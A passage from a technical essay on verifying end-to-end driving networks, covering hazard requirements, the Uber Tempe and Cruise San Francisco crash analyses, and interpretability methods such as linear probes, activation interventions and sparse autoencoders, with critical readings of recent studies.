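All these requirements change with the operating conditions. On a wet road where the car can slow at only 3 m/s², it needs 42 metres and 5.3 seconds to stop. If the network can reliably recognize a pedestrian at only 30 metres in the rain, the developer can improve the network, limit the car to about 12.5 m/s in the wet, or exclude rain from the operational design domain.

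| Hazard | Fact to encode | How accurately | How early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car hits a crossing pedestrian | Where she will be while the car brakes | Within 1 m | At 23 m, looking 2.8 s ahead |
| Car drives over someone it has hit | Whether anyone is under or against the car | Doubt counts as yes | Before the wheels turn again |
| Aircraft lands on an occupied runway | Whether anything is on the runway | Down to the size of a person | 60 m above the ground, about 16 s before touchdown |
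| Insulin pump causes low blood sugar in the night | Whether blood sugar will fall below 3.9 mmol/L | Within 1 mmol/L | 30 minutes ahead |

The figures in the last two rows are illustrative, and a manufacturer would have to derive its own. The aircraft is flying at 70 m/s down a standard three-degree slope, and the pilots or the autopilot need enough height to climb away. The pump needs a long lead time because insulin already under the skin keeps working after the pump stops.

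Engineers can test each row by measuring how early a probe can read the fact from the network's activity. But a network that passes may still fail to act on what it encodes, as TransFuser++ did.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the NTSB reconstructed how the software classified her during those seconds.

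| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
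| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been. Without a record it could not calculate her speed, so it usually treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough for a new record to build up, the software assumed she was a vehicle or bicycle travelling along the traffic lane, as these usually do. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design made no allowance for jaywalkers.

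At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg, but by 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible. Uber had programmed the car to suppress braking for one second in an emergency, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but she was looking down at her phone. With 0.2 seconds left, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. It hit Herzberg at about 63 km/h.

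Uber limited braking to 7 m/s² and limited how quickly it could build up. At 20 m/s, with the same 0.3 seconds of latency as before, the car needed about 48 metres to stop, a distance it covered in 2.4 seconds at that speed. The software placed her in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late for the car to stop before reaching her.

The car did not need to stop completely to avoid hitting her. Volvo, which built the car, simulated how its emergency braking system would have performed if Uber had not switched it off during automated driving. The system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations, because slowing the car would have given her time to get across. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, so this result is probably somewhat optimistic.

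The list should require the system to represent that an object is the same one it detected half a second ago, and how fast it is moving sideways, whatever the object is. This is more useful than requiring the system to recognize pedestrians, though failing to do so was a real weakness. Uber's car could have braked for a vehicle or an unknown object too, if it had kept track of something moving steadily across the road towards its lane. Uber later changed the software so that it keeps its record of an object when the classification changes. Fortune (2019) reported Uber's claim that the revised system would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. But Uber was assessing a crash it already knew about, so the claim is little evidence of how the system would handle the next unusual pedestrian.

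### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath. The investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator includes a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Cruise paid for the analysis, and parts of the public version are blacked out, but the analysis criticizes the car's behaviour in some detail.

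| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk against the signal |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car commands braking and steering |
| 0 | It hits her at about 30 km/h and registers a side impact |
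| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her for about 6 metres |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

Exponent concluded that the first impact might have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it either. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) argues that the car had enough time to stop. Both use the same calculation, which found that the car had to command the brakes at least 0.78 seconds before the impact to avoid hitting the pedestrian. She landed in the car's lane at that moment, so the software would have needed to react instantly.

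Koopman's argument is stronger when he points to the earlier warnings. The software had tracked her as she stopped in a lane of traffic, and 4.8 seconds before the car hit her, its predictions were consistent with a collision. It checked whether anyone would cross the Cruise car's path, but not whether two other road users might hit each other. An analyst using STPA might have caught this by asking what could put a person in front of the car too late for it to brake. The system would then need to represent likely collisions in neighbouring lanes early enough for the car to slow down before anything lands in its path.

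The second movement is the clearer failure. The collision detector used tracking data from just before impact to estimate where the car had been hit. At that moment the relevant lidars were detecting only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the detector placed her beside the car. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to move to the outermost lane after the kind of side impact it had inferred. It was already in that lane, but failed to register this because of a labelling error in its map. A side camera captured her feet and lower legs throughout. The car stopped again only because her body was resisting its movement and its wheel speeds no longer matched.

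Exponent found that the unsteady classification did not contribute to this second movement, because after a collision the software treated everything other than a large vehicle as a vulnerable person. Her position was what mattered. The Cruise car waited a twentieth of a second, although it had no deadline to move. A car that has just hit someone should have to stay put until something confirms that nobody is underneath.

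Neither investigation found a failed sensor or computer that explained the crash. ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard, which a car could cause even after passing every check for faulty components.

### Why investigators could read the errors

Investigators could reconstruct both crashes in this much detail because engineers had written the categories by hand. Uber's software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other", and Cruise's collision detector sorted impacts into front, rear, left and right. Investigators could therefore tell when each wrong entry occurred and what it meant. Exponent could replay the Cruise car's perception, prediction and planning frame by frame. Cruise used a learned model to predict other people's movements, but investigators could still read the tracks it took as input and the paths it gave as output.

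If the car in Tempe had used an end-to-end model that produced no map of nearby objects, investigators would still have had the sensor recordings, the planned path and the car's movements. They would have known that the car reacted to Herzberg too late, but not why. The network might have missed her, registered her as stationary, expected her to move along the next lane, or predicted her path correctly and driven on regardless, and each of these failures needs a different repair.

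Had the car used an end-to-end model, investigators could have rerun the network on edited recordings, for example with the bicycle removed, if the company had kept the exact version and all its inputs. They could also have trained a probe to detect the pedestrian in the network's activity. Both methods would help, but a probe can make errors, so its output is weaker evidence than a log entry. The fault would also be harder to correct, because developers would have to retrain the model and check whether the fault had gone, whereas Uber's engineers could change the rule that discarded the pedestrian's track.

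But readable categories did not prevent either crash. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before its crash, and anyone at the company could have questioned the rule in the code about discarding tracks.

### Hazards and categories missing from the list

Uber's designers did not plan for jaywalkers, although jaywalking is common. Cruise's case was more unusual, and Koopman notes that staff described tracking a pedestrian through such an impact as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The situation may have been very unlikely on any given trip, but a fleet that drives millions of miles will meet many situations that each seem too unlikely to list.

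ISO therefore has developers evaluate unknown hazardous scenarios separately from known ones, and keep watching for new ones after release. Developers can roughly estimate how many hazards they have missed by having two teams draw up lists independently. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so if it is equally good at finding the rest, its 30 are half of a total of about 60. The two lists together contain 50, which leaves about ten that neither team found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The true number of hazards is probably higher, because two teams of car engineers tend to overlook the same things.

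Even a complete list of hazards might not match how the network divides up the world. Cummings gives the example of a tiger, which a person sees as an animal but an image network detects as clusters of edges that tend to occur together. She also cites evidence that such networks could fail to recognize familiar objects in unexpected poses, such as a motorcycle lying on the ground. Her examples are from 2021 or earlier, and newer networks may do better. But the pedestrian hit by the Cruise car was also in an unexpected pose as she tumbled off another car's roof, and the Cruise car last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before hitting her.

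A network might have a feature that responds to nearly every pedestrian in the test images but represents something like "upright thing with moving legs". The network would pass a test for encoding pedestrians but miss someone lying in the road. Tests therefore need to include people who are lying down, in wheelchairs, carrying furniture or pushing bicycles. Some methods search a network for features that nobody thought to list, which could reveal such a mismatch before it causes a crash.

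A requirement can also be too specific. A network might encode "something will be in my lane in two seconds" without distinguishing people from dogs or rolling bins. A probe for pedestrians would find little, so the network would appear to fail even though it had the information it needed to brake. It is therefore safer to define requirements by where something will be and when, and to include what kind of thing it is only if the car should respond differently to different things, such as a child and a plastic bag.

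## Testing whether the network encodes and uses a given fact

Suppose the list requires a network to encode where a pedestrian will be in 2.8 seconds. Engineers can check for this with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers that they fit to predict one chosen quantity. A successful probe shows that the network contains the information. To find out whether the steering depends on it, engineers have to change those internal numbers and see whether the steering changes too.

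### Fitting a linear probe

In the simple junction model, the planner query has 384 numbers. An engineer wants to know whether the query encodes that a pedestrian will be in the car's lane within three seconds. She collects recorded drives and labels each moment "yes" or "no", which is easy because the recording shows where the pedestrian went next. She then runs the network on every moment, without retraining it, and saves the 384 numbers. Finally, she fits the probe on some of the drives and tests it on the others.

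score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₃₈₄z₃₈₄ + b

probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Here z₁ to z₃₈₄ are the network's activity, and the fitting procedure adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. If the quantity has more than two possible values, such as which square of a grid a car will occupy, each value gets its own weights, and the prediction is the value with the highest score. For a measured quantity such as a distance, the weighted sum is the estimate. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) uses this form to monitor a robot.

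The probe is deliberately simple because a weighted sum can compute much less by itself than a large second network can. A large network might work out the pedestrian's path from any activity that still contained the camera image, so its success would reveal little about the first network.

The engineer also has to choose which layer to probe, and usually tries many. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) fitted probes at 33 layers of OpenVLA, a robot model, for facts such as whether one object is on top of another. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and found that classes became steadily easier to separate in deeper layers. They attributed this to the last layer, which has to separate the classes linearly. A fact that the network does not have to output may follow a different pattern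 and can become harder to detect in later layers.

Plain accuracy is a poor score for rare events. If a pedestrian steps out in 1% of the recorded moments, a probe that always answers "no" is 99% accurate. Researchers therefore often use the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that the probe finds. A probe that always answers "no" finds none, so its recall is zero.

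### Controls

A good score might come from the input, the probe or the way the engineer divided the data, so she needs some comparisons.

The tester should also fit the same kind of probe to the network's raw inputs. If it does equally well, the network may only be passing the information along. This comparison is demanding when the inputs already include each car's position and speed, because a probe that computes a weighted sum of them can predict where a car moving steadily will be in one second. The same probe can recognize very little from pixels, so almost any image network will beat it, and a probe on an early encoding of the picture is a fairer comparison. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, used encodings of the scene as their baseline and found that probes on the model's inner layers still predicted changes in the scene better.

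She should also probe an untrained copy of the network, with the same design but random weights. Random layers can transform the input in ways that make a fact easier to read, so only the improvement over the untrained copy is evidence of learning.

Another control is to shuffle the labels, for example by giving each drive the labels of a different drive, and fit the probe again. The activity now has no real connection to the labels, so the score on new data should fall to chance. If it stays high, the probe is probably identifying individual drives and reproducing the labels assigned to them.

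If the engineer splits the data frame by frame, the probe may be tested on frames nearly identical to those it was fitted on, because recordings often contain ten frames a second and neighbouring frames barely differ. She should hold out whole drives instead, preferably on different streets.

A probe that passes all these checks may still be detecting something that often occurs alongside the fact. If most pedestrians in the data cross at crosswalks, a probe for "will step out" may be detecting crosswalks. The engineer can test for this with cases where only one is present, such as a person crossing away from a crosswalk, as Elaine Herzberg did.

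### The Othello experiments

Some of the best-known evidence that networks form world models comes from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over each other's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a language model only on lists of moves, and it learned to continue games with legal moves. Probes that were themselves small non-linear networks could then read the state of the board from the model's activity with high accuracy, although nobody had shown the model a board. Linear probes did badly. The researchers also altered the encoded board, which in certain situations changed the model's moves.

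A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes work well when trained to predict whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, which is what the model encodes. The earlier probes had been trained to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The player about to move is black on one turn and white on the next, so to recover the colour a probe has to combine ownership with whose turn it is, and no weighted sum of the two can do that.

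*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) later found similar linear encodings in much smaller models. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) criticized the earlier methods but reached the same conclusion, using evidence it described as more direct and drawn from a wider range of models.

An engineer who probes a driving network could make the same mistake as the first Othello researchers. She might probe for whether a pedestrian is on the pavement or in the road when the network instead encodes whether the pedestrian is in the car's path. Driving is also harder to probe than Othello, because the rules of Othello determine the state of every square exactly.

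### Encoded but not in control

A network can carry information through many layers even if later layers make little use of it. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a case of this in robots that follow written instructions. They changed only the object named in the instruction, for example from ketchup to milk, with both objects in reach. In simulation, four models went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in at most 13%. Two of the models gave similar results on real robots.

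Linear probes on those two models could nevertheless identify the requested object almost perfectly. The probes read the part of the network that processes the instruction, which names the object, so a probe on the words themselves would presumably do as well. The result does show that the information was still present inside the network when the robot reached for the wrong object.

The models made some use of language. When the researchers replaced the instruction with a random sentence, one model's success rate on a set of tasks with varying goals fell from 98.0% to 11.7%. The models probably rely on a shortcut. Robot training data often pairs each scene with a single task, so a model can infer the task from the scene. Jiang and colleagues do not claim to have found the causal mechanism, but they show that a robot can succeed at its usual task without following the instruction. A buyer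 who tested only the usual tasks would not notice this problem.

### Changing the activity to test use

An intervention tests use more directly. The engineer takes the weights of her probe as a direction in the network's activity and pushes the activity along it:

z′ = z + αw

With a positive α, the probe's score for "a pedestrian will be in the lane" rises. She then runs the rest of the network on the altered activity. If the car now plans to brake for the same camera image, the plan depends on something along that direction. She should also try pushes of the same size in random directions, because a large enough disturbance may change the plan regardless of what it represents. A very large push can also produce activity that never occurs in normal driving.

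A push that has no effect is harder to interpret, because the direction that best reads a fact out of the network may not be the one the network uses. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, probed a model controlling a robot arm that had to put two mugs on plates. A linear probe accounted for about 96% of the variation in the white mug's height in new episodes. But when they pushed the activity along that probe's direction, the mug typically ended up 2.2 mm lower with a push towards "higher" than with an equal push towards "lower". They then fitted a probe for the effects of actions and combined it with the model's final layers to calculate a better direction. Pushes of the same size along this direction raised the mug by 12.9 mm. An engineer who had tried only the first direction might have wrongly concluded that the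 model did not use the mug's height.

A cruder intervention replaces much more of the network's activity at once. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), Grant, Zhao and Wang recorded the activity of the robot model π0.5 during one task and injected it when the robot had a different scene and instruction. The robot followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, though the figure for another model was only 52.1%. In a test with a real arm, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position, and the arm still reached for the old position, even if nothing was there. The injected activity clearly controls the movement, and it seems to encode a place to reach for rather than an object to find. But replacing so much activity at once cannot isolate a single fact, such as whether a pedestrian is about to step out.

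### Three driving models and the cars around them

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) combined probes and interventions to study whether driving models predict the movements of other cars. One of their three models learned by behaviour cloning (copying recorded driving) and another by reinforcement learning (trial and error in a simulator). The third, SMART, is an imitation model that predicts the paths of many vehicles at once.

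All three models learned from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of nine-second traffic scenes. The first two used about 90,000 scenes or fewer because the researchers' simulator could not handle scenes with traffic lights or overpasses. The models receive numerical descriptions of nearby vehicles instead of camera images. None is ready for the road. The reinforcement-learned model reached its goal in 98.9% of unseen scenes and hit another vehicle in 2.3%, while the behaviour-cloned model reached its goal in 58.7% and hit another vehicle in 7.3%.

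The researchers divided the area around the car into an 8 by 8 grid of squares, each 12.5 metres wide. They used probes to predict which square another vehicle would occupy one, two, three or four seconds later. The table gives the probes' F1 scores, averaged over the squares, minus the score of a probe on the raw inputs, in percentage points.

| Model | 1 s ahead | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
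| Behaviour-cloned, 80,000 training scenes | 6.1 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Reinforcement-learned, 1,000 scenes | 7.3 | 7.6 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Reinforcement-learned, 10,000 scenes | 5.6 | 4.7 | 0.6 | −0.8 |

The advantage of probing the behaviour-cloned model's activity rather than its raw inputs shrank quickly for predictions further ahead. SMART's advantage shrank less over the four seconds. After training on more scenes, the reinforcement-learned model crashed less often, but its activity became no better than the raw inputs for predicting other cars four seconds ahead. Jeon and colleagues think the model increasingly concentrates on the near future. Its advantage may also have declined partly because more data can improve a probe on the raw inputs.

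A model can show a positive difference and still predict other cars poorly. For the behaviour-cloned model, the F1 score for other cars stayed below 10%, whereas probes for the car's own future position scored above 50%. The model encoded other vehicles slightly better in its early layers than in its later ones, so the choice of layer mattered.

The researchers also tested the models with every other vehicle removed from the simulated scenes. Both the behaviour-cloned and the reinforcement-learned models left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, even though empty roads should be easier to drive on. The models may have been using other cars as a shortcut, perhaps as a sign of where the road goes. Empty roads are also rare in the training data, so ordinary distribution shift could explain the result. Training on more scenes reduced the drop in performance.

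### One second of warning

To see when the models encoded danger, Jeon and colleagues compared the probe's signal before collisions with its average over whole episodes. In the behaviour-cloned model, the signal was weak and spread out four, three and two seconds before a collision, and became clearly concentrated near the car only in the last second. The reinforcement-learned model showed a similar pattern, but it rarely crashed, so there was much less data.

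The car in the earlier stopping example, travelling at 15 m/s, needs 23 metres to stop. With one second of warning, it is only 15 metres from a stationary obstacle. It travels 4.5 metres before the brakes act, which leaves 10.5 metres for braking:

impact speed = √(15² − 2 × 6 × 10.5) ≈ 10 m/s

So it would still hit the obstacle at about 36 km/h. Under the same assumptions, one second is enough only below about 30 km/h. Steering might help. An obstacle moving away leaves more time, and an oncoming car leaves less.

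However, all of these cases ended in a collision. If a model predicts danger early and brakes in time to avoid a crash, the case is not included in the analysis. The result therefore shows that the signal was late when the models crashed, but not how often it is late in general. A comparison with near misses would help to answer that.

### What the interventions changed

For the intervention test, the researchers changed the encoded future position of another vehicle in an early layer. They then used a second probe, in a later layer, to read the car's own plan. In some cases they made up a future for the other vehicle, such as one that placed it in the car's path, to see whether the plan would adapt. In others they corrected a wrong prediction.

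| Model | Plan changed after a made-up prediction | Plan changed after a correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-cloned | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
| Reinforcement-learned | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

The results are decent evidence that plans sometimes depend on predictions about other cars, though the response varied with the kind of change. The behaviour-cloned model changed its route in 20 of the 23 cases where it should have, but sped up in only 4 of 15. Slowing down matters most for safety, and the reinforcement-learned model did so in 9 of 16 cases.

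The samples are small because the researchers labelled the scenes by hand. For the behaviour-cloned model, 36 of 59 is 61%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 72%. The researchers do not report how often a random change would have altered the plan. In the few examples they show, a random change sometimes left the plan unchanged and once made it zigzag.

The grid is also too coarse for most of the requirements on the list. About three traffic lanes fit in one square, so the probe often cannot distinguish a car in the next lane from one straight ahead. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers only 5.6 metres in four seconds, so she might never leave her square, but the list required her position to within one metre.

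The most important limitation is that the researchers used a probe to read the car's plan from the later layer and did not let the car drive with the altered activity. A changed plan in the table therefore means only that the later layer changed, and the car might not have braked. Repeating the test in a closed-loop simulator and measuring the braking itself would be more convincing, and seems worth requiring before anyone relies on such a result.

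### Reading the four outcomes

Suppose an engineer has tested whether, by the time a car is 23 metres away, its network encodes that a pedestrian will be in the car's path.

The best result is that the network encodes the fact and uses it. In that case, the probe beats its controls before the deadline, and changing the encoded fact makes the car brake in simulation. She then has some reason to expect the car to brake in similar scenes that nobody has tested, but she still has to measure how often it misses someone. To support a limit of one miss in 1,000 with 95% confidence, she would need about 3,000 varied test cases with no misses, and some apparent misses would be the probe's errors.

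If the network encodes the fact but doesn't use it, as with the object the robots were told to fetch, a better camera is unlikely to help. It makes more sense to train the network on pairs of scenes in which only this fact changes the right action, such as the same street with and without someone about to cross. Before concluding that the network doesn't use the fact, the engineer should try more than one direction for the intervention. Until the car's behaviour changes, whoever approves it should not count the encoding in its favour, although a separate runtime monitor might use the probe's output.

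If the network encodes a fact too late for the car to stop at a given speed, the fact should count as missing at that speed. Engineers will notice late encoding only if they score the probe separately for each lead time, because most moments in a drive are easy and an average over all of them can hide the failures.

If the probe does not find the fact, the network may lack it, or the engineer may have looked in the wrong layer or defined the fact in the wrong terms, as the first Othello researchers did. She can define it differently, try other layers and allow a slightly more flexible probe, using shuffled labels as a check. She can also run closed-loop tests. If the car reliably stops for people in many different scenes, even without crosswalks and other obvious cues, its network must encode something useful about them. Searching the network's activity without a particular fact in mind,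 for instance with a sparse autoencoder, may show what it encodes. If none of this works, the person deciding on the handover should assume that the network does not encode the fact.

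## Searching for features nobody thought to test

An engineer can fit a probe only for a fact she already has in mind. She might never think to test whether her network uses the car in front to help interpret traffic lights. Researchers found signs of this in a published driving model by searching its activity without looking for any particular fact. Their main tool was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses the first network's activity as a combination of a few features from a learned list.

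### Splitting activity into features

Looking at a network's internal numbers one at a time rarely helps, because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network encodes more facts than it has numbers, so it represents each fact by a pattern across many numbers, and the patterns overlap. A sparse autoencoder is trained to recover these patterns from recorded activity, without labels.

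Write x for the activity at one moment, such as the 384 numbers in the junction model's planner query. The autoencoder computes a strength for every feature on its list, as a weighted sum of the numbers in x. It keeps the k highest strengths and sets the rest to zero, along with any that are negative. Then it rebuilds the activity from the features that remain:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i, which is usually zero, and dᵢ is that feature's direction in the activity. Training adjusts the weights and directions to reduce the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original activity and the rebuilt version:

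loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

The autoencoder can use only k features at a time, so it has to learn directions that each account for a lot of the activity when they appear. Gagvani and colleagues used 384 features with k = 24 and trained on 415,663 moments of recorded driving. Some features tend to stop being used during training, so they added a second term to the loss that trains these "dead" features to reconstruct what the others missed. Even so, 44 of the 384 were never active in 106,360 validation scenes.

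Researchers disagree about how long the list should be. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) used a benchmark based on a large user study and found that long lists and few active features contributed most to making each feature represent one thing. But *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) found that in robot models, longer lists mainly produced more dead features. Motzkus and Bernhard tried lists of 64 to 1,024 features on a driving model called GTRS and chose 256, because longer lists spread information about the car's own motion over several features.

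An autoencoder can rebuild the activity almost perfectly and still lose information the controller needs. Grant and colleagues averaged a robot model's activity over its 50 planned action steps before rebuilding it. The rebuilt activity accounted for more than 95% of the variation, but the robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3% because averaging had removed the difference between approaching an object and handling it. Engineers should therefore measure how the controller behaves when it runs on the rebuilt activity before they interpret any features.

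### Naming a feature

The autoencoder produces numbered features without names. To name one, an engineer looks at the scenes where it is strongest and tries to work out what they have in common. Motzkus and Bernhard first grouped features that tended to be active together, and found groups for junctions, following other vehicles and straight roads. They also traced features back to the camera image to produce heatmaps of the pixels that mattered to each feature. They warn that these maps can mislead, since a feature might represent the weather, or respond to everything except a certain object.

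Swann and colleagues examined when each feature became active during a recorded robot task, then checked whether the same pattern appeared in other recordings. They matched 95 of 120 randomly chosen features to a recognizable event or scene. The standard is generous because a feature that responds to only one recorded scene also meets it.

Naming a feature after the scenes that activate it most strongly can also make the name too narrow. One of the robot features was most active when the gripper pinched something thin, such as the edge of a plate, and about half as active when it gripped cans and blocks. The pinching scenes alone suggested the name "pinch grasp", but the feature may encode how far the gripper is open.

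The engineer should therefore also look at scenes where a feature is only moderately active, and at scenes that fit its name but don't activate it. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats such names as hypotheses to test with controlled experiments, which seems right.

### Linking features to the output

A very active feature may have little influence on what the car does, or may count against the path it chooses. In one scene that Motzkus and Bernhard analysed, a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was very active but lowered the score of the chosen path, which went straight on.

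The simplest test is ablation. The engineer sets the feature's strength to zero, rebuilds the activity and runs the rest of the network. Activation patching replaces the strength with its average over many scenes instead, which is less likely to create activity the network never normally has. If f is an output, such as the score for obeying traffic lights, the feature's effect in that scene is

effect = f(z) − f(z with zᵢ replaced by its average)

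With 256 features, this takes 256 extra runs for every scene. Attribution patching is a faster approximation. It multiplies the slope of the output with respect to the feature by the feature's distance from its average:

estimated effect = (∂f/∂zᵢ) × (zᵢ − average of zᵢ)

One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all the features at once. The estimate is good if the output changes roughly linearly, but it can be badly wrong if the output is already near its maximum. Suppose the traffic-light score is 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), and a feature raises s from 0 to 5. The score is then 0.993, and replacing the feature with its average would lower it to 0.5. But the curve is almost flat at 0.993, so attribution patching estimates a drop of only 0.03 instead of 0.49.

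Motzkus and Bernhard used attribution patching to choose candidate features and then tested them with activation patching. This is a sensible way to save time, but a feature that attribution patching underestimates may never be tested with activation patching. In GTRS, the traffic-light score is at its maximum whenever the scene has no traffic light, so underestimates seem quite likely there.

### A car ahead and a traffic light

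GTRS scores each candidate path separately for progress, avoiding collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and so on. Motzkus and Bernhard took a group of features that respond to a car ahead and used patching to find which scores they affected. For paths that would hit the car ahead, these features had a much stronger effect on the collision scores, as they should. But one of them, feature 58, also influenced the traffic-light score.

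They suggest that a car close in front often means a queue at a junction, so the network learned to associate the two. This explanation is a plausible guess. The patching supports the influence, but only on the ten strongest scenes for each feature.

Human drivers use this cue too, and it does no harm while it agrees with the light. It becomes dangerous when the car ahead runs a red light or when there is no car ahead. GTRS obeyed traffic lights almost perfectly on the test data, scoring 0.999, but that is weak reassurance if the cue and the light nearly always agree there. An engineer could test for the shortcut with scenes in which the two disagree.

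The unused rear camera mentioned earlier was in a model called iPAD, which the same study examined. The researchers found no measurable gradient from the model's prediction to the rear image, meaning that small changes to the image would not affect the plan. They suspect that other models trained on the same data may have this problem, since the data apparently doesn't require a model to use the rear view. Such a model might brake as hard with a lorry close behind as with nothing behind it.

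### Switching off three features

Motzkus and Bernhard also tried to improve GTRS by ablating features 59, 71 and 177. They chose feature 177 because it negatively influenced several scores, and the other two because they were closely correlated with it and also influenced several scores.

| Measure | Nothing switched off | Three features off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
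| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Both columns include the autoencoder. The original model without it scored 0.524, so the real improvement over the original is 0.069.

The researchers do not say which scenes they used to choose the three features, or mention setting any aside for scoring. If they used the same scenes for both, the result could partly be luck. There are about 2.8 million ways to choose three features from 256, and switching off some of those combinations would raise the score on a particular set of scenes by chance. The researchers chose features by influence instead of trying every combination, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A stronger test would choose the features on one set of drives, score the model on others, and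 compare the result with switching off three random features.

The choice of autoencoder also affects the score. With nothing switched off, the different top-k autoencoders trained for GTRS scored between 0.418 and 0.552, and the best of them beat the original model.

Slower driving might explain much of the improvement. In the NAVSIM formula given earlier, losing 0.1 of progress lowers the bracketed sum by only 0.1 × 5/12 ≈ 0.04, whereas raising the drivable-area term from 0.746 to 0.875 multiplies the whole score by about 1.17. The researchers used an extended version of this score, but they describe the altered model as more conservative. They could have tested this explanation by comparing the altered model with the original adjusted to prefer slower paths. If that did equally well, switching off the features would have no advantage over simply making the car drive more slowly.

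### Route intent and reliance on vision

Gagvani and colleagues looked for groups of features in their junction model. They kept the 258 features that were active in 0.5% to 50% of validation scenes, then linked pairs that tended to be active in the same scenes. This produced four main groups, which were strongest in slow left turns, slow right turns, slow straight driving and fast straight driving, respectively. When they assigned each scene to its most active group, the group matched the route instruction 98.3% of the time.

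The route instruction is one of the network's inputs and goes straight into the planner query. Finding it in the same query four layers later is a useful check on the method, because the right answer is known, but it isn't evidence that the network inferred where the car was going or understands the road. Speed, which separates the two straight-on groups, is also available from the car's past motion.

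The overall accuracy of 98.3% also depends heavily on the straight-on scenes, which were easiest. The groups matched 99.8% of them, 92.9% of left turns and 86.4% of right turns. To produce that average, between 78% and 89% of the scenes must have been straight on, so always answering "straight" would have been right at least 78% of the time.

The researchers tested how much the features depend on the camera by running 9,000 images through the network, each with all three route instructions and two past motions (stationary and a steady 6 m/s). They then split the variation in the features by source.

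| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Route instruction alone | 26.1% |
| Past motion alone | 24.0% |
| Route and past motion in combination | 16.9% |
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with the other inputs | 18.5% |

In a combination, the effect of one input depends on another. For example, a red light might change the features a lot when the car is moving but very little when it has stopped.

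The two image shares add up to the one-third mentioned earlier. They would be zero if the model ignored the picture, so it does use its camera. The experiment probably understates the role of vision somewhat, because it varied the route much more than real driving does. It paired every image with a left and a right turn, even where there may have been no road to turn into.

More importantly, the share of variation doesn't measure influence on the car's behaviour. A cloudy sky might change many features without affecting the plan, while a child in the road might change only a few and should still make the car brake. I would want the same analysis of planned braking, using only scenes where a careful driver would brake. If braking in those scenes depended mostly on the car's past motion, the model would not be safe to release, whatever its average across all scenes.

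### Editing the picture

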